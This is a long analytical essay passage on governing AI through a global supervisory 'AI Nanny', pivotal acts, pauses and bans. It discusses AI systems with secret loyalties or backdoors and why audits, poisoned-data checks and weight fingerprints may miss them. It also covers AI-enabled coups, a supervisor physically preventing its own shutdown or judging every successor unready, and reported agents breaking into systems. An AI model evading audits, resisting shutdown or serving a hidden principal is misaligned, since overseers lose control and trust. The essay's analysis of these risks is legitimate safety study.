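Writers on AI alignment discuss the solitary route as a "pivotal act". *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* quotes Arbital's definition, which covers actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". Yudkowsky's usual example is an AGI that burns all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He offers it as a rough measure of how much power the task requires, not as a recommendation.

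Yudkowsky argues that something so drastic is needed because milder measures would not last. In a passage quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagines someone setting GPT-4 loose on Twitter to make scientifically well-informed arguments on every topic. He says this would not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later, or an open-source group from doing so six months after that, and concludes that "there are no pivotal weak acts."

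Burning the chips would not have a lasting effect either. A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* points out that the act would not be pivotal unless something also prevented factories from making new GPUs. Whoever carried out the act would therefore also have to run a supervisory AI, or something like it, to watch every chip factory indefinitely.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky writes that he would accept an AGI that performed a pivotal task with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He considers these odds a great improvement because he expects nearly everyone to die otherwise. Somebody who puts the risk from ordinary AI development at 5 percent would see the same act as a reckless gamble with their life. A party acting alone could go ahead without settling this disagreement.

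The AI researcher Andrew Critch, in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions*, objects even to planning a pivotal act, in which one team with a safe AGI shuts down all other AGI projects by force, though not necessarily with violence. He had met many people who thought this was the best way to reduce the risk, but he considers their arguments flawed. He also thinks the belief harms institutions that adopt it, because a laboratory known to want to destroy everyone's GPUs will frighten other people, whatever its motives.

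An example shows how this fear could lead to rash action. Suppose a rival government values the present situation at 100, being dominated by the laboratory's owners at 20, and the situation after a successful attack on the laboratory at 60. If the government thinks the laboratory will succeed with probability p, waiting is worth 100 − 80p, so attacking is better once p exceeds 50 percent. The government would be acting on its beliefs about the laboratory, true or not, so a false rumour could start a war. If the laboratory expected an attack, it would have a reason to launch its AGI before finishing the tests.

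In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch instead proposes a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions each take some of the steps. He accepts that coordinating them takes more effort, but thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risk-taking.

Defenders of the concept reply that Arbital's definition does not require anyone to act alone or use force, so a treaty that made a lasting difference could qualify. One commenter on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* suggests a gentler act, using AGI to make fast-running emulations of human brains and then running thousands of copies of the best thinkers. This would not destroy anyone's property, but it might alarm a rival government just as much. A commenter on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects that the concept nudges people toward heroic actions, which are mostly not how people make complex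 systems safer.

The two sides differ mainly over whether governments and companies can act in time. If Yudkowsky is right that they cannot, Critch's process will still be under way when somebody builds a dangerous AI. But a team that acted alone would still need to persuade governments. The commenter who raised the problem of new GPUs adds that the team would have to become the government, take over governments or win them over to keep society from collapsing afterwards. An AGI able to do all this safely might not be much easier to build than a full Friendly AI. Winning governments over also seems harder after the team has destroyed their computers than before.

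### A hidden override

A cooperative project still has to employ particular people to build the system. One of Goertzel's critics asked whether they would secretly program the AI Nanny to obey only them. Goertzel agreed that they might, but thought two things made it less likely. The developers would be safer without a secret password, because anyone who suspected there was one might capture and torture them to get it. An open, international and democratic development process would also make such a trick harder.

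The threat of torture gives developers a reason to avoid suspicion rather than a reason to be honest. Outsiders cannot see whether an override password exists, so honest developers are in nearly as much danger as dishonest ones. An AI Nanny that secretly obeys the dishonest ones can also send robots to protect them. Developers who work inside a military base have little to fear from kidnappers, and the government that owns the base may have ordered the override.

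Other penalties are also weakest against the parties that pose the greatest threat. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares the parties that might tamper with an AI's loyalties. Hostile states have the most skill and hardly any budget limits, yet if caught they risk only diplomatic consequences and possible sanctions, while an insider risks prison. Sanctions would matter little to a state that expected to gain control of the whole world, and after the launch there might be nobody able to impose them.

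Someone might also control the supervisor without stealing a password, if the AI itself were secretly loyal to them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, calls an AI secretly loyal if it advances the interests of a particular actor, its "principal", without operators, auditors or users knowing. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* explains that such a loyalty can be narrow or broad both in when the AI acts on it and in what the AI does. The AI may act only on a signal, such as a code word, or look for chances to help its principal in every situation. It may take one fixed action or use its own judgement about what would help.

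For example, a narrowly loyal supervisor might ignore one data centre whenever a certain string of letters appears in its records. A broadly loyal one might inspect the principal's rivals a little more often, interpret unclear rules in the principal's favour, and recommend the principal's friends for promotion. The broadly loyal supervisor needs no instructions after launch, so it has no password that a developer could reveal under torture.

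An AI can also favour someone without anyone planning it. In July 2025, users discovered that xAI's model Grok 4 looked up the stated views of Elon Musk, the company's owner, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that explanation is right, a supervisor's developers could sincerely deny building in an override and still be wrong about what the supervisor would do.

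### What would a rival have to check?

Goertzel's open process would help most if inspectors could tell from the supervisor's code whose interests it would serve. That might be possible for the designs he preferred, which have an explicit list of goals. A trained network has no such list. Its code is fairly short and mainly describes how to multiply and add numbers. Its behaviour depends on its billions of weights, so two supervisors with the same code but different weights could serve different people's interests.

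If China had to decide whether to trust a supervisor that American engineers trained, its inspectors would have to examine at least the training data, the weights, the system's behaviour and the hardware. Each check would leave something unverified.

Searching the training data for examples that teach favouritism may not find them. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, data that looks harmless can pass on a model's traits, even after filtering. An attacker can also split the harmful material between early and late stages of training, so that neither part looks suspicious by itself. In one experiment, just 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) into a filter meant to block dangerous requests.

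Inspectors could next test the supervisor's behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models of three sizes to encourage extreme actions in favour of a particular politician, but only under narrow conditions. With realistic amounts of information, auditors who could only question the models could not distinguish them from ordinary models. Asking the models directly never worked, even when the auditors knew the general form of the loyalty. Auditors did better once they knew which politician to look for, but still missed most cases. The models were fairly small and their fault was narrow, so the experiment does not show how hard it would be to detect a broader loyalty in a larger system.

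Inspectors have no practical way to guess the trigger if its makers choose it well. A random string of 12 letters has 26¹², or about 95 million billion, possible values. Testing them all at a million a second would take about 3,000 years.

Inspecting the weights is more promising, because tampering can leave traces there. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes three signs that distinguish models with backdoors from clean ones. Backdoored models behave normally under almost all conditions, so the researchers wanted a test that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or its effect. Such a test is well suited to detecting code words, but it would probably be less useful against a supervisor that had no trigger and always favoured its principal.

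Researchers could look for a broad loyalty by checking whether one person or country has more influence over the network's actions than similar people or countries do. Such influence is already hard to distinguish from ordinary knowledge about a famous person. The check is even harder for a supervisor because it has to obey the officials in charge, and a hidden loyalty to one of them may look much like legitimate obedience.

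Finally, the inspectors have to confirm that the system they examined is the one in use. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from all the weights, changes if even one weight changes. Both governments could compare fingerprints, or retrain the network separately from the same data and see whether they get the same result. But somebody has to compute the fingerprint on the machine that runs the supervisor, and a tampered chip could output the right fingerprint while running a different system. Even if the weights are the right ones, the supervisor could receive false camera images. The whole examination also has to start again whenever engineers install an update.

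*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* is nevertheless fairly optimistic about defence, because a secret loyalty serves a specific party. Inspectors can list the likely principals and test the supervisor for loyalty to each. They might show it a thousand pairs of laboratory records, identical except for the owner's nationality. If it recommended closing 90 percent of the Chinese laboratories and 60 percent of the American ones, they would have found a bias, even without knowing where it came from. The method fails if the supervisor recognises the test or if the real principal is not on the list.

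Rivals would also have to worry about how few people an override requires. After signing the treaty that bans biological weapons, the Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme with tens of thousands of staff, and Western governments learned its true size only when some of the staff defected. Poisoning a training run might take only a handful of people, so far fewer people could defect and reveal it.

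*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends that a government project set up a separate team to develop ways to verify international agreements, including controls inside chips, and work with other countries on common standards. Starting early makes sense because a government is more likely to believe the result of a test its own scientists helped design.

### From an override to a coup

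*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Coups have always needed many helpers, especially soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse, but capable AI could replace them. The paper identifies three dangers: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the most powerful AI. Its proposed remedies include rules that forbid AI to help with a coup, audits for secret loyalties, and giving several parties access to advanced systems so that none has a monopoly.

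Davidson told Selcuk Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that every leader's power is limited because governing takes thousands of other people, who can refuse to cooperate. A soldier must disobey an illegal order, and officials can question or delay a president's instructions. But developers can design AI for "complete obedience", and a leader with enough obedient AI workers and drones would no longer need anyone's consent.

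The AI Nanny would already control worldwide surveillance and a vast number of robots, so anyone who could secretly command it would have the means for a coup everywhere at once. Without such a system, someone planning a coup with AI would first have to put AI into the army, the police and the civil service. A supervisor that only licensed training runs would give its controller less power, but the controller could still let one company train a forbidden model and use that model for a coup.

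A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a person who seizes power with AI would probably make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power. The plotter has to trust the AI with the takeover and cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. A secret override therefore gives its makers less than they hope for if they have not solved the reliability problem. This risk should deter careful plotters, but people who attempt coups are often overconfident.

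### The argument from tyranny

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan considers what could make a totalitarian regime last. He thinks such regimes have been weakest at succession. After Stalin and Mao died, less committed leaders took over and relaxed the system. Freer and richer countries also weakened these regimes by showing people who lived under them what they were missing. New technology could remove the first weakness by prolonging a ruler's life or identifying disloyal successors, and a world government would remove the second. Caplan guessed there is about a 5 percent chance that a worldwide totalitarian government will arise within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

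His figure is only a guess, but his account of what ends tyrannies helps us judge an AI Nanny. A tyrant who controlled one could leave it running after death, with orders that no successor could relax. No free country would be outside its reach. It could also detect conspiracies early, which no secret police has done reliably for long.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) explains how AGI could make institutions last much longer than those run by people. Human institutions drift because each generation interprets their purpose differently. An institution run by AGI could store a detailed record of its founders' values, and AI systems that understood those values could apply them to new cases. The institution could also compare its current systems with stored earlier versions, and restore the earlier versions if the current systems' judgement had changed.

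Digital storage makes the record almost immune to decay. Suppose a stored digit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted before the next check. If the institution keeps three separate copies and goes by the majority, the record is wrong only when at least two copies fail. The chance of that is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about three in a million, and more copies would lower it further. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such an institution could pursue its founders' values for millions of years, perhaps trillions, if nothing outside it was strong enough to interfere.

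Their argument applies equally to a cruel regime and to a constitution that protects everyone's rights. This is a problem for supporters of an AI Nanny, because the methods that would best reassure people that the supervisor would last, such as goals that nobody can change, would also keep a bad supervisor in power.

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin feared that a successful takeover could produce a global totalitarian government, which might become extremely corrupt and eventually fail catastrophically. Its opponents might turn to catastrophic terrorism. He also described a "mafia state", which officials run for their own profit. They care mainly about staying in power and making money soon, so they make poor long-term decisions.

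Corruption among those who control a supervisory AI could be as dangerous as fanaticism. Officials in a mafia state might sell permission to train forbidden models. The surveillance would then be just as oppressive but no longer provide the protection that justified it. Turchin also thought that whoever took over the world with narrow AI would more likely have nationalist or sectarian aims than want to prevent superintelligence. They would control rival AI projects to protect their own power, and might keep underestimating the danger of their own AI.

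### Would a race be any better?

Supporters of a supervisor can answer that power will become concentrated even without one. Davidson told Gultasli that he sees perhaps a 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion within five years. An explosion caused by software improvements would be the most destabilising kind, because it would need no new buildings that outsiders could notice. A company might keep its best systems for its own research, leaving a few hundred or a few thousand people in control of a very powerful technology that most of society hardly knew about. He adds that outsiders already cannot tell whether companies have biased their models in their own favour.

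Davidson also expects countries without advanced AI to become dependent on those that have it. He predicts a few huge projects, perhaps one in China and several in the United States, because large projects benefit disproportionately from extra computing power and no army wants to rely on the second-best model. Britain and most of Europe would then have access to AI equivalent to top human talent only as long as the US government allowed it.

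If that forecast is right, rejecting a supervisor does not preserve today's balance of power. But a race may end with several winners that can limit one another, whereas an AI Nanny would be instructed to prevent any rival from appearing. The AI Nanny's advantage is that people can discuss its constitution before it takes power, while nobody negotiates the constitution of the company that wins a race. This helps only if the negotiators divide the supervisor's powers. A supervisor under a single government would have the concentrated power that people fear from a race, and would have it sooner.

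### When the majority is cruel

Goertzel's list contains one protection against abuse, an inhibition against actions whose result "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew about it beforehand. This rule would stop a tyrant whom nearly everyone hated, but it would work less well if the victims were few.

In a hypothetical country of 100 million people, 80 million want to ban the religion of the other 20 million and put their children in state boarding schools. The government asks the AI Nanny to find the families through its surveillance network and take the children to the schools in its self-driving cars.

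Goertzel's wording refers to a majority of humans, so the 80 million do not decide the matter by themselves. The AI Nanny has to predict how eight billion people would react. If a strong majority means two-thirds, about 5.3 billion people would have to oppose the plan before the rule applied. The minority makes up a quarter of 1 percent of humanity, so its protection depends on whether enough other people would object. The rule lets the AI Nanny help the government even if 40 percent of people would object, 10 percent would approve and the rest would not care.

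The words "if they knew about the action in advance" improve the minority's chances, because an oppressor could not avoid the rule by keeping the boarding schools secret. But people's reactions depend on how an action is described. Many who would object to "taking children from their parents" might accept "compulsory education in a divided region", and the rule does not specify which description the AI Nanny should use to predict their reactions.

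Now suppose the government uses its own police, and the AI Nanny considers stopping them. If the religion is unpopular worldwide and a strong majority would oppose a rescue, the rule inhibits the AI Nanny from protecting the children. Doing nothing breaks no rule, because the inhibition applies only to actions. Its mandate to end involuntary death would give it a reason to stop mass killing, but not a persecution that leaves its victims alive, fed and housed.

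The families could not hide behind encryption either, because the AI Nanny would have to suppress any that blocked its surveillance.

One remedy is a list of rights that no majority can override. Somebody would have to write the list and decide how the AI Nanny should apply it, and people have long disagreed about such lists. Another is to let any group block an action that would seriously harm it. This would protect the religious minority, but it would also let the owners of a dangerous laboratory block its closure, since they are a minority too and closure would seriously harm them. To distinguish these cases, the AI Nanny would need a theory of which harms people may legitimately impose on others. A human court could make that judgement and be replaced if it judged badly, which is a reason to keep such decisions out of the supervisor's goals.

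### Dividing authority

Authority over a supervisor includes the power to build it, order it to act, change its rules and shut it down. Different people can hold these powers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes dividing authority in this way within a single government. Congress would give a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models and any extension of their permissions. One team would estimate the risks and another would manage them, and the project would plan how to respond if its own members tried to seize power.

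These measures could stop a rogue director, but they would not reassure China, because the same government appoints everyone involved. Other countries need their own powers over a supervisor in order to trust it.

A multilateral veto is the most familiar way to give states reason to trust the supervisor. If every member has to approve an action, no government can turn the supervisor against another member. But the same rule can block justified actions. If each of ten states independently had a 90 percent chance of approving the justified closure of a dangerous laboratory, all ten would approve only about 35 percent of the time. If the laboratory belonged to a member's own army, that member would presumably never approve.

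A shared off-switch divides power differently, by allowing the supervisor to act until enough members stop it. The designers then have to choose how many are enough. In the following illustration, ten states hold keys. Each has a 10 percent chance of wanting to shut down a good supervisor for selfish reasons, and a 50 percent chance of being willing to shut down one that has gone bad:

| Keys needed | Chance that states shut down a good supervisor | Chance that states shut down a bad one |
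|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7% | 95% |
| 6 | 0.015% | 38% |
| 10 | Almost none | 0.1% |

Requiring a simple majority for a shutdown would usually fail to stop a bad supervisor. Requiring three keys would work much better, but would cause some wrongful shutdowns. The figures are calculated as if states decide independently, which they often do not. Allies tend to act together, and a powerful country could bribe or threaten three small ones. If a supervisor favoured eight of the ten members, the other two could not shut it down because they would have only two keys.

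A low threshold also appeals to a country that wants to build forbidden AI, because it could do so once the supervisor was switched off. The designers could reduce this temptation by also connecting the switch to the large data centres, so that shutting down the supervisor would stop all major training runs, including that country's own. A country with hidden computers would still gain, so the arrangement depends on finding nearly all of them.

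Davidson has proposed kill switches for another purpose, to stop the United States from cutting off its allies after promising them access to superintelligent AI. The allies would hold switches to American data centres. He calls the idea extreme but thinks it would promote peace. The United States would know that it would lose the data centres if it broke its promise, and the allies would no longer have to fear being abandoned. Europe could bargain for this because the chip industry depends on ASML's machines. Countries left out of an agreement between the United States and China could use the same leverage to demand keys to a supervisor.

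The supervising work can be divided too. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* advises governments to buy AI from several suppliers and to get the tools for testing each AI from someone other than its supplier. A supervisor could similarly consist of three systems, built in the United States, China and a third country, with any closure needing the support of at least two. If a would-be tyrant had an independent 10 percent chance of corrupting each system, the chance of controlling at least two would be 2.8 percent. The benefit would be much smaller if all three had been trained on the same poisoned data.

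None of these arrangements works if the supervisor can physically prevent people from using the switch. The AI Nanny would control the doors, cars and robots around every key-holder, so it could stop them from acting together while never openly disobeying anyone. States could keep a means of destroying the data centres that does not depend on the supervisor's network. Plan A does this by placing the data centres within a rival's reach. A supervisor that can only grant or refuse computing power is easier to share, because it cannot physically keep people from the switch.

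## When would the supervisor step down, and what must people learn first?

States can use a shared off-switch to shut down a supervisor that goes wrong. Goertzel wanted a delay rather than a permanent halt, so states also need to decide when a working supervisor should step down. A handover condition is the date or event at which a supervisory AI must give up its powers. To choose one, states need some idea of what people should have learned by then.

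### What is the delay for?

The AI Nanny would give people time to work out, in Goertzel's words, "what kind of Singularity we really want to build and how". These are separate problems, and solving one would not solve the other. The technical problem is how to make a superintelligence reliably pursue the goals people give it. Choosing those goals is a question about values, such as whether a superintelligence should let people copy their own minds, or how it should divide up the resources of other planets.

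Goertzel would like some copies of himself to stay much as he is now, without dying, and others to merge with immensely powerful AI minds. He wants everyone else to have the same choice, including the option to remain an ordinary human. But when a critic asked what would happen after the 200 years, he replied that he had no idea and that this was the point. He thought people would know much better by then what was possible.

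The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord use the term "long reflection" for a period devoted to the question of values. In Ord's account, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a lasting low level, then takes the time it needs to work out what future would be best before doing anything irreversible. An AI Nanny could provide the necessary safety, but it might spoil the reflection. People who know a machine is watching may hesitate to defend unpopular ideas. The machine would also have to predict majority opinion to decide what it may do, which gives it a reason to influence the debate. A supervisor that only counts computer chips would interfere less with the reflection.

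People may always disagree about values, so a supervisor that waited for everyone to agree might never step down. A more realistic aim is agreement on a next step that leaves most other choices open. Even that will not satisfy everyone, because someone who thinks that minds far above the human level should never exist will not accept a plan that lets volunteers become such minds.

### Four handover conditions

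**A fixed date** is easy to verify, and nobody has to judge whether the world is ready. But the date isn't tied to what people have learned, and Goertzel called his 200 years "somewhat arbitrary". People might be ready long before then, or still not be ready when the mandate ends. In the second case, Goertzel suggested launching the AI Nanny again, perhaps with a better handover condition devised in the meantime. His list of goals doesn't allow for this, because under them the AI Nanny would hand control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people who could relaunch it. A known date also encourages everyone to prepare for a race starting the day after.

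**A demonstrated result** ties the delay to its purpose. The supervisor steps down once researchers have shown that they can build a safe superintelligence, but this is hard to show. To be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of launches end in catastrophe, people would need to see about 300 launches without a catastrophe. Alignment researchers can practise on systems too weak to take over the world, but Scher and colleagues point out that the methods must then work the first time on a system strong enough to do so.

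Laboratory tests give weaker evidence. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) models tests in which a system with a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 10 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance fails 20 percent of the time. Suppose people think these two risk levels are equally likely. If an unchanged system then passes ten independent tests in a row, they should be about 76 percent confident that it is the safer kind. Such tests can expose an extremely dangerous system, but they are poor at distinguishing a fairly dangerous one from one twice as dangerous.

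**A vote** suits the question of values, because people have a claim to decide what risks to run with their own lives, but it cannot settle whether a design is safe. Voters might also postpone the launch forever, which Bostrom compares to a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. This could happen even if each voter's preferences were consistent. If healthy, middle-aged people always dominate the vote and always want superintelligence to arrive in 30 years, each new generation of them will postpone it again. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this in a world with many developers. He worries more about a single dominant actor or an international body with broad discretion over timing, and successful supervision of the whole world would create one or the other.

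**The supervisor's own judgement** about when to step down might be the best informed, but the supervisor would be ruling on its own dismissal. An AI Nanny instructed to prevent threats to its goals would have a reason to judge every successor unready. It could also approve a dangerous successor because it shared the designers' mistake. Anyone who understood enough to check its verdict would hardly need it, so the people relying on it would have to take it on trust.

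Designers could combine these conditions, for example by requiring a scientific result and then a vote. Each added requirement lowers the chance of a premature handover but raises the chance that the supervisor never steps down. If a world that was ready had an 80 percent chance of passing each of three independent checks, it would pass all three only about half the time.

### Writing the test in advance

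To base the handover on a result, the designers must specify what counts as enough understanding, and they must do so before the delay begins, when they understand least. Writing a good test requires already knowing much of what there is to understand. If physicists in 1900 had written a test of whether people knew enough to release the energy of atoms safely, they could not have mentioned neutrons, which nobody discovered until 1932. Operators control a nuclear reactor by controlling its neutrons, so a team could have met every requirement in the test and still built a reactor that ran out of control.

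The problem is only partly circular. People can often recognise a solution that they could not have found, and designers can list some necessary conditions in advance, though they cannot know that the list is sufficient. For example, a test might require auditors to find every hidden loyalty that another team had planted in a hundred models. Failing would show that people were not ready, but they could pass and still not be ready, because the test might omit something basic that nobody has discovered yet, as the neutron once was.

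The designers could instead choose judges and let them decide what to test. Experts in 2150 would know about discoveries that nobody can foresee today. But the designers would have to decide who counts as an expert, and the answer might depend on institutions that the supervisor or its controllers had shaped for more than a century.

### What counts as enough confidence?

Most proposals for a halt rely on judges in this way. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) quotes a public statement of October 2025 that calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public strongly supports building it and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers can do so safely and keep it under control. Its signatories include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another AI pioneer. The statement covers both purposes of a delay, since scientists would judge the technical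 question and the public would decide whether it wanted the result. But the quoted words set no threshold. If nine alignment researchers in ten thought a design was safe and the tenth expected it to kill everyone, supporters and opponents could each claim the wording favoured them.

Scher and colleagues suggest more detailed conditions but leave the specifics open to debate. Alignment researchers might need a track record of several years in which they solved the problems they set out to solve, and an established consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. Governments might also need strong controls against misuse and a single, globally monitored project that proceeded cautiously. World leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. A track record is harder to fake than a consensus, but it would come from work on systems weaker than superintelligence.

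Some American bills would lift a restraint once an institution acts, regardless of what researchers have learned. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a separate bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would pause the development of advanced AI. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. That condition is easy to verify, and it makes sense for a pause meant to give regulators time to prepare. It would be a poor handover condition for a delay meant to solve alignment, because a government can hire staff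 and write rules while alignment remains unsolved.

OpenAI proposed smaller steps on 30 November 2026. The industry would set limits on how far AI may surpass people, and raise them as safeguards improved and human abilities grew, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). At the first threshold, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour. This eases the circularity, because people would only need to understand the next system, not the final one. The difficulty that Scher and colleagues describe remains, since one of the steps would produce the first system that could take over if it tried.

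The steps also need a scale, and OpenAI suggests perplexity, along with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, accepts that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without reaching the next threshold. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits.

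### Finding the flaw too late

Goertzel's "Oops" conceded that people could not undo a fatal flaw they noticed soon after the launch. They would learn fastest in that early period, having never run the system at full power before, but his design would stop them from acting on what they learned.

One reason to accept a supervisor that nobody can correct is that a correctable one is easier to capture. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the design has a fatal flaw, and people would notice half of such flaws in time. A way to correct the supervisor would then prevent a disaster 5 percent of the time. If it raises the chance of capture by less than 5 percentage points, and capture would be just as bad, the designers should include it. Nobody knows either number, but leaving it out makes sense only if it would add more risk of capture than the risk it would remove by letting people fix flaws.

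The designers could reduce the conflict by making some changes easier than others, for example by letting people take powers away from the supervisor but never add or redirect them. A would-be tyrant would then gain little by taking control of the procedure, though someone who wanted to build a forbidden AI would still gain a great deal. The designers could also have the supervisor's powers lapse every ten years unless a human assembly renews them. With a 95 percent chance of renewal each time, a supervisor would have only about a 38 percent chance of lasting 200 years, so advocates of a long delay would have to accept that the delay would probably end early.

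Switching off a supervisor after many years also has dangers. Bostrom, like Davidson, warns of a sudden burst of progress when a pause ends. In the extreme case, consumer hardware could run a superintelligence by then. The longer a flawed supervisor runs, the harder it may be to remove safely, even if it does not resist.

### Can researchers learn enough under a ban?

A long delay is useful only if safety research can continue. Bostrom expects this research to be most productive after an AGI is built but before it is widely deployed, because researchers could study the real system under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He suggests that very rapid progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of fairly fast progress and several years of moderate progress, after which it would become very slow. If he is right, a ban on building AGI rules out the most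 useful period, and most of a 200-year delay would add little. He favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing before full deployment.

Scher and colleagues think this would be too late, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training. They also doubt that a short pause would give AI systems enough time to solve alignment themselves, since early AGIs might not be able to solve it quickly and more capable ones would be riskier to rely on. They think such a plan might work in sufficiently cautious hands, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

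Under their draft, researchers could still study existing models, train small ones and work on theory. The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act could be stricter for the largest models. The Standard reports that the House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that developers could not train, modify or fine-tune them during the pause. Researchers could presumably still examine such a model as it was, but apparently could not legally retrain it, even in an experiment to remove a dangerous tendency.

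Unlike a ban, an AI Nanny would give researchers a mildly superhuman AI to study. Its builders would have to do alignment research on such a system, and later researchers could study its behavior over decades. That evidence would be valuable, although the system they were studying would also control their laboratories.

A ban also leaves time to produce more capable researchers. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, with guidance from people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. Such people would take decades to be born, grow up and learn the field, so anyone who thinks present-day researchers cannot solve the problem has a reason to want a much longer delay than Bostrom does.

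### What does waiting cost?

Goertzel's fifth premise is that a permanent or very long restraint on new technologies is undesirable, though his own 200 years could easily count as very long. Bostrom's recent work gives the premise its strongest support from the point of view of people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, because about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence, though nobody knows how many of those deaths it would prevent.

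In his simplest model, people have 40 years left to live on average. A superintelligence that kept them as healthy as 20-year-olds would raise this to about 1,400 years. If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

so when x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the promise of a very long life. If a superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

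The choice between launching now and never launching leaves out the possibility of waiting while the risk falls. For that case, Bostrom derives the number of years to wait:

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p₀ is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. With a starting risk of 50 percent that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years. If it falls by half each year, four years are enough. If it falls by only 1 percent a year, an immediate launch is best in the model, because waiting reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths during the delay.

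A working AI Nanny would change this calculation if it prevented many of the deaths during the wait. If it cut the death rate by 90 percent, the best delay in the nine-year case would rise to about 32 years, which is still far short of 200. Goertzel's advice to be patient therefore makes more sense for an AI Nanny that can cure diseases than for a supervisor that only guards chips.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and the paper leaves out people who do not yet exist. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence* expected people to cite the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied that he would not endorse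 the paper's point of view all things considered.

Counting future people gives a very different answer. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) treats delay as an enormous loss, because each year without advanced technology leaves the resources of space unused. But it shows that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a 200-year delay would be one five-millionth of that time, so lowering the risk by one in five million would make up for it. On this view, how long a supervisor takes matters far less than whether it reduces the chance of losing the whole future, including the chance that it never steps down.

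### Should the restraint ever end?

Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, argues for the ban mainly on the grounds that people could lose control of AI, citing recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other companies' systems. That reason supports a ban only for as long as people cannot control superintelligence. Anyone defending a permanent ban would also have to argue that people will never be able to control it, or that they could never be sure enough of their control to try building it.

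An argument from human dignity does not depend on the risk. Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026) reports on a column in which Sanders cites Pope Leo XIV, who wrote that nothing should ever replace or surpass humanity. If surpassing people is wrong in itself, no discovery about alignment could justify it, and the delay no longer has a technical purpose. Someone who does not share this belief may reply that binding future generations to it is unfair, especially if they would live much longer without the ban.

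A ban on superintelligence is compatible with Goertzel's premise about technology in general, because people could still develop medicines and narrower AI. But it could rule out his AI Nanny, which would exceed human abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders's office, defines superintelligence to include systems that match those abilities across a broad range of tasks. A human agency or a narrow program would have to enforce the ban instead. A later Congress could repeal it, so even a permanent law would be easier to undo than a 200-year AI Nanny.

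The two bills were still in committee when The Standard described them, and Sanders intends to revive the legislation in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. OpenAI's leaders want limits that can rise, so permanent restraint is not their goal, but they wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control.

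### When is a delay worth it?

A simple formula brings the main quantities together. Let p₁ be the chance of a good transition to superintelligence without a delay, and p₂ the chance after a delay of T years. Let h be the yearly risk of some other catastrophe that destroys civilisation, and q the chance that the supervisor works and then steps down. A delay gives a better chance of a good transition when

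q(1 − h)ᵀp₂ > p₁.

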